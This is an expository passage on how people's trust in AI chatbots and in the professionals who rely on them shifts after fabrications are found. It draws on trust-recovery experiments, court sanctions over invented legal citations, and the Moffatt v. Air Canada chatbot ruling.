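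One person in those other groups trusted Drew less "in hindsight" and decided that it had seemed credible only because it was so pleasant. Another concluded that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie to me". Both reinterpreted an earlier part of the conversation that had contained no error. These are individual remarks, but they show that discovering an error can change how people see exchanges they had been happy with at the time.

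The correction came within minutes, before anyone had acted on the claim. Users might react very differently to an apology for dosage advice they received a month ago. A chatbot that only replies when someone writes to it would also have no occasion to bring up the old answer, and a correction on a webpage may never reach the people who saw the original error. Users will therefore learn of many late-discovered errors from other people or from the consequences.

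The way an assistant handles its error doesn't always affect how users' trust recovers. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2025) describes an experiment in which a language model made an error while answering trivia questions. The researchers tried three ways of limiting the damage and found no difference between them in how trust recovered. Trust in the model also recovered far more slowly than people's ratings of how reliable its individual answers were. People can apparently accept that an assistant's new answers are good and still trust it less because of the old error.

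Indirect evidence comes from an experiment with the roles reversed, in which AI caught a human's mistakes. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. In half of the conditions, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid course. The adviser then corrected the mistake alone, found it by asking an AI assistant to check, or was alerted to it automatically by the AI. All participants ended up with a valid schedule.

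The mistake lowered people's trust in the adviser and their willingness to return, but the AI gained no trust by catching it. The loss was smallest when the AI stepped in automatically, though the differences between the three kinds of correction were not significant. With about 26 people per condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. If the result carries over to chatbots, a person or tool that exposes a fabrication may get little credit, and people will mostly hold the error against whoever gave the advice.

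### Invented cases in court

When a professional passes on a chatbot's advice, the recipient deals with the professional rather than the chatbot. For example, a client or judge who receives a brief with invented cases deals with the lawyer who signed it. Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for filing documents with fabricated citations. The courts treated these filings as failures to verify, not as excusable errors by a tool.

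The person who failed to check isn't always blamed. Blanchard and colleagues also describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. In both kinds of case, responsibility fell on the party with a duty to make sure the information was right. Lawyers owe that duty to the court, but customers don't owe it to an airline.

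Fabrications are unusually likely to be discovered in court, because anyone can look up a citation and the opposing side has a strong reason to do so. A chatbot's false summary of a novel or a friend's medical symptoms would rarely have a reader who is looking for errors. Even so, any count of fabrications in court filings includes only those that somebody found. A rising count could mean that lawyers are filing more invented cases, or that judges and opponents are checking more citations.

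The lawyer also discovers the error after relying on the answer in public. A lawyer who believed the invented cases were real, like those fined $5,000 in the early case, may have used the same chatbot for other filings in the meantime. Those filings are like the 139 unchecked answers, except that they affect real clients. Besides adjusting her estimate of the chatbot's accuracy, she has to check each filing, because any of them might contain another invention that she would have to correct.

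A court penalty doesn't show how the sanctioned lawyer's trust in the chatbot changed. She might stop using chatbots, or continue and read every case before citing it. If she accepts the court's view that the failure was hers, she may lose more confidence in her own checking than in the chatbot. To test this, researchers would need to ask sanctioned lawyers separate questions about whom they blame, how far they trust the tool and what they now use it for, since the answer to one may well not predict the others.
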